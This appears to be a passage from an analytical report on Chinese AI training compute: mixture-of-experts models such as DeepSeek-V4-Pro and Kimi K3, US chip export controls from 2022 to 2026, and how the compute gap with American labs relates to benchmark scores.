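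The largest Chinese open-weight run is now probably Kimi K3 or a later model. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, announced K3 in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the release of the full weights on 27 July. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, more than Qwen2.5-72B has in total. Training K3 on 12.6 trillion tokens would match Qwen2.5-72B's compute. If Moonshot used only the 15.5 trillion tokens it used for K2, K3 used as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If it used 33 trillion, as V4-Pro did, K3 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half of Llama 3.1-405B's total from two years earlier.

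Tech Buzz China Insider reported that Meituan, a food delivery company, had disclosed a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in June 2026. V4-Pro has the same total, but comparing the two models' training compute also requires the number of active parameters and training tokens.

### How mixture-of-experts models held totals down

Chinese open-weight models became much larger in total parameters between 2024 and 2026. Kimi K2 has 14 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, yet Moonshot trained it with 38 percent of the compute used for Qwen2.5-72B. This is because training compute depends on active parameters, and Kimi K2 has fewer than half as many active parameters.

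DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 22 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, but only 0.67 times as many are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 1.83 times as many tokens, and multiplying these two ratios gives the 24 percent increase in compute. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active, the run would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times Qwen2.5-72B's total and not far below the estimate for Grok-3.

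Developers have also made their models sparser, meaning that a smaller share of the parameters is active. The share was 13 percent in Hunyuan-Large, 5.5 percent in DeepSeek-V3 and 3 percent in V4-Pro. Ant Group's Ling-1T uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that is always on, according to the company's paper *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896.

Sparsity creates difficulties that a FLOP count doesn't measure. All the parameters have to be in memory, even though each token uses only some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an 865-gigabyte download, compared with about 145 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-72B at 16-bit precision. Training is also harder, because the router has to spread tokens across hundreds of experts without overloading some and leaving others underused. Moonshot developed a new balancing method for K3 to address this.

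The savings can still be large. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5 to 10 percent better on held-out tests. The 6ND rule puts V4.1-Flash's training compute at less than half of V4-Pro's and 55 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the design, so sparsity explains only part of the gain.

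## What did the estimate show about the compute gap and US export controls?

When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for almost two years, and the largest American training runs were several times bigger. The size of this one run adds very little evidence that the export controls caused that gap. The controls probably did limit Chinese developers, but the evidence for that comes mostly from chip supply and from the developers' own remarks.

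### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that they would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses.

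One of the original limits was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia stayed under it by giving the A800 and H800 slower links. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe that limit as badly designed, given the models people could train on chips below it. The department tightened its thresholds in October 2023, which ended legal sales of both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new thresholds. The H20 has plenty of memory, but it performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's speed.

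Only these two rounds could have affected Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 the department also required a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. The department reversed this decision in July, when Nvidia announced that it would get the licences (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

The next change loosened the controls further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must score under 21,000, calculated by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores 36,000,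 so the presumption of refusal still applies to it. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers.

The number of chips that arrived is a separate question. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips instead.

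The latest rule tightens the controls again. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the shipping restrictions. The rule itself, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), gives a more specific aim, to make it harder for companies from countries such as China to train advanced models on American chips.

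According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million on the same scale of speed times bits, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would take ten months to complete a training run the size of Qwen2.5-72B's. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department fears buyers will pass them on.

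### A slowdown that began before the controls

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared how fast training compute had grown in China and elsewhere. It split the models in its database by whether a developer was headquartered in China, and kept those that were among the ten largest in their group at release. Limiting these to language and multimodal models released since 2018 left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

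Epoch AI then fitted a trend line to each group on a logarithmic scale. Outside China, compute grew 4.8-fold a year over the whole period. In China, growth slowed to 2.9-fold a year in October 2021. At that pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level developers elsewhere had already reached, so the gap was about 8-fold (2.9 × 2.9).

The exact numbers depend on the method. In another reasonable fit, Chinese compute grows 3.5-fold a year after a jump in April 2021, which shortens the lag to a year and a half. Following only the largest model in each group gives growth of 3.1-fold a year in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Chinese compute grew more slowly in every version, but the difference was sometimes much smaller.

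The slowdown in Chinese compute growth began in October 2021, a year before the first US export controls, so the controls cannot have started it. Extending the two main trend lines backwards puts the gap at about 1.6-fold at that point and 2.7-fold when the controls arrived, so it was already widening by about two-thirds a year. The slowdown may have happened because Chinese developers had been increasing their compute unusually fast while they caught up, and could not sustain that pace.

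This does not rule out an effect from the controls, however. Epoch AI allowed each trend line at most one bend, so if the controls caused a second slowdown in 2023 or 2024, the method would have blended it into the first. One would also expect a delayed effect, since Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023 and keep using them afterwards.

### How far the controls explain the gap

Lin Junyang, who was the technical lead of the Qwen team, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Lin said Chinese companies use most of theirs to meet daily demand, while OpenAI and others put huge resources into research on the next generation. eWeek took these remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. They describe total computing power 16 months after Qwen2.5 came out, and in the quoted parts Lin does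 not say how much of the shortage is due to export controls.

Chip supply links export controls to the compute gap more directly, because Chinese companies could not easily replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips made by Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, work properly, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC. They attribute this partly to US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Huawei's software was also less reliable than Nvidia's. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware.

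Blablová and Rahman say that most of the million Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s. The H800 was no longer legal to sell, so most of the 2024 deliveries were probably H20s. A million H20s have about the same peak arithmetic speed as 150,000 H100s. By that measure, Huawei's 200,000 chips nominally added another 50%. Smugglers probably also brought in tens of thousands of better Nvidia chips.

Even so, Qwen2.5-72B needed only a small part of this supply. The training could have been done in 23 days on 10,000 H800s, which is 1 percent of a million chips. If Alibaba had used only H20s, it would have needed about 67,000 to finish in the same time, or 7 percent of the year's deliveries. That would be a serious commitment for one company, but Alibaba could also use chips it had bought earlier. These figures give no reason to think this was the largest run it could have managed.

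Alibaba may instead have chosen a model of this size because it takes less compute to run than a larger one. It trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 248 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta used 39 for Llama 3.1-405B. At Meta's ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with roughly 180 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. That model might have made better use of the training compute, but generating each token would have taken 2.5 times as much compute. At 16-bit precision, two H20s have enough memory to hold Qwen2.5-72B, while Llama 3.1-405B needs at least nine.

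A shortage of chips could explain a preference for small models, because they leave more capacity for other customers. But Meta was under no such restriction and made almost the same choice for Llama 3.1-70B, at 214 tokens per parameter. Meta also trained and released a 405B model, while Alibaba released nothing on that scale in 2024. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Qwen3-Max, a closed Alibaba model from September 2025, used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the compute of Qwen2.5-72B and less than half that of Meta's 405B model. The lack of a 405B-class model is better evidence of a constraint than the size of the 72B, though Alibaba could also have decided that such a model was not worth the money.

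Final training runs are also a poor guide to how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI found that they made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, were 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If Alibaba's share was in the same range, it spent another three to nine dollars on research computing for every dollar it spent on final runs.

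A chip shortage could do the most harm by limiting research experiments, which don't count toward a released model's training FLOP. A company with too few chips can protect its main training run by cutting experiments, and may end up with a weaker design a year later. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, compared with $216 million at Zhipu and $141 million at MiniMax. Those differences are much larger than the fivefold gap in training compute between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-405B, but they also reflect how much money each company had.

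### Whether better software makes the controls futile

Two months after the release of Qwen2.5, Gupta and colleagues argued that chip controls were futile. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20s, which were legal to buy. Gupta and colleagues examined the published code and found that Tencent used 16-bit arithmetic, split the model's parameters and training state across many chips, and let the chips exchange data without going through the main processor. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory helped, because large models are often limited by memory before arithmetic speed.

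They also found that Tencent had used restricted A100s and H100s for other models, and said Chinese companies could get such chips by stockpiling them before a rule takes effect, smuggling them, or renting them through cloud services. They predicted a cycle in which the US bans a chip, Nvidia sells one just below the new limit, and Chinese developers learn to use it. Five months later, the US restricted the H20, which fits the first step of that prediction.

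The example proves less than the paper's title suggests. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it has less than a sixth for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. Hunyuan-Large took at most 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H20s could perform in about 68 days at 40 percent utilisation. The same chips would need two years for a run as large as Llama 3.1-405B's. Better software made a medium-sized run practical on slow chips but did not make up for the difference in scale.

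American companies can also use these techniques, and on better hardware. Gupta and colleagues themselves call 16-bit training a de facto standard. Epoch AI made the general point in April 2026 that if both sides gain equally from a technique, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. It saw no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find new algorithms faster, because testing ideas at scale also takes compute. Blablová and Rahman think Chinese developers can still train advanced models under the controls, but at a much higher cost.

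The evidence of smuggling and renting shows that the controls did not fully cut off access to compute. That could be a reason to abandon them or to enforce them better. The US government chose better enforcement for renting with the November 2026 rule.

### Similar scores from a fifth of the compute

A developer with a fifth of the compute does not end up with a model a fifth as good. Scores rise slowly with compute, so a model usually needs several times as much for a modest gain, and developers who come later can reach the same score with less. In its technical report on Qwen2.5, the Qwen team compared its 72B instruct model with Llama 3.1-405B, which took 4.8 times as much compute:

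| Test | Subject | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions from many fields | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, with questions replaced regularly | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 55.5 | 41.6 |

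Meta's model leads by at most about two points on the first four tests. Qwen2.5-72B is far ahead in mathematics and programming, the subjects where the team had added the most data.

The mathematics score is the least trustworthy. Many MATH problems are on the web, and a model that saw them in training may partly remember them, a problem called contamination. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in a subset of MATH and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small specialised model, reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half the problems, while a Llama model of similar size did so for about 4 percent. On problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. The Qwen team also used the data from its mathematics model to train the general Qwen2.5 models, so the 72B probably saw many of the same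 problems.

Contamination is a weaker explanation for the LiveBench result, because the test's questions are replaced so that models cannot have seen them. Qwen2.5-72B still came within a point of Llama 3.1-405B, and better data is a likely reason.

Training a model on another model's output, often called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on text from its reasoning model R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI reports that the 32B version then scored 62.1 percent on GPQA, well above the 72B's 49 percent, although its pretraining had taken less than half as much compute. However, training R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and including that brings the 32B model's total to 7.5 × 10^24, almost as much as for Qwen2.5-72B.

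Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but not tenfold. It also warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on output from its model Claude. In its account of Qwen2.5, the Qwen team mentions only its own models as sources of synthetic text, so there is no good evidence that the 72B model owes its scores to American models.

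### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, an American model has always had the highest score on Epoch AI's combined capability index. In figures from around the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. That is much shorter than the lag of one and a half to two years in training compute. The same data show how loosely the two are connected:

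| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.8 | 127 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |

Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 3 is lower here than in its main database, but both figures are about a hundred times the one for DeepSeek-R1, which scored the same as Grok 3. Part of the explanation is that R1 and the later Qwen model reason at length, so they use more compute when they answer. Epoch AI also considers both Grok models inefficient for their size. The scores are uncertain by several points.

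At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models in these data scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147 that April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, also reported a gap. The best American model it tested beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

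In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so". It guessed that the gap in total computing power had stayed about the same, which would explain why Chinese models had not fallen further behind, but it lacked the data to be sure. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said at the conference where Lin spoke that the real gap might be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models that public comparisons miss.

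Epoch AI thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much in the following two to three years. American companies were building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies faced export controls and limited domestic chip production. Epoch AI said Chinese laboratories could get more compute by smuggling chips or renting foreign data centres. The US government restricted such rentals seven months later.
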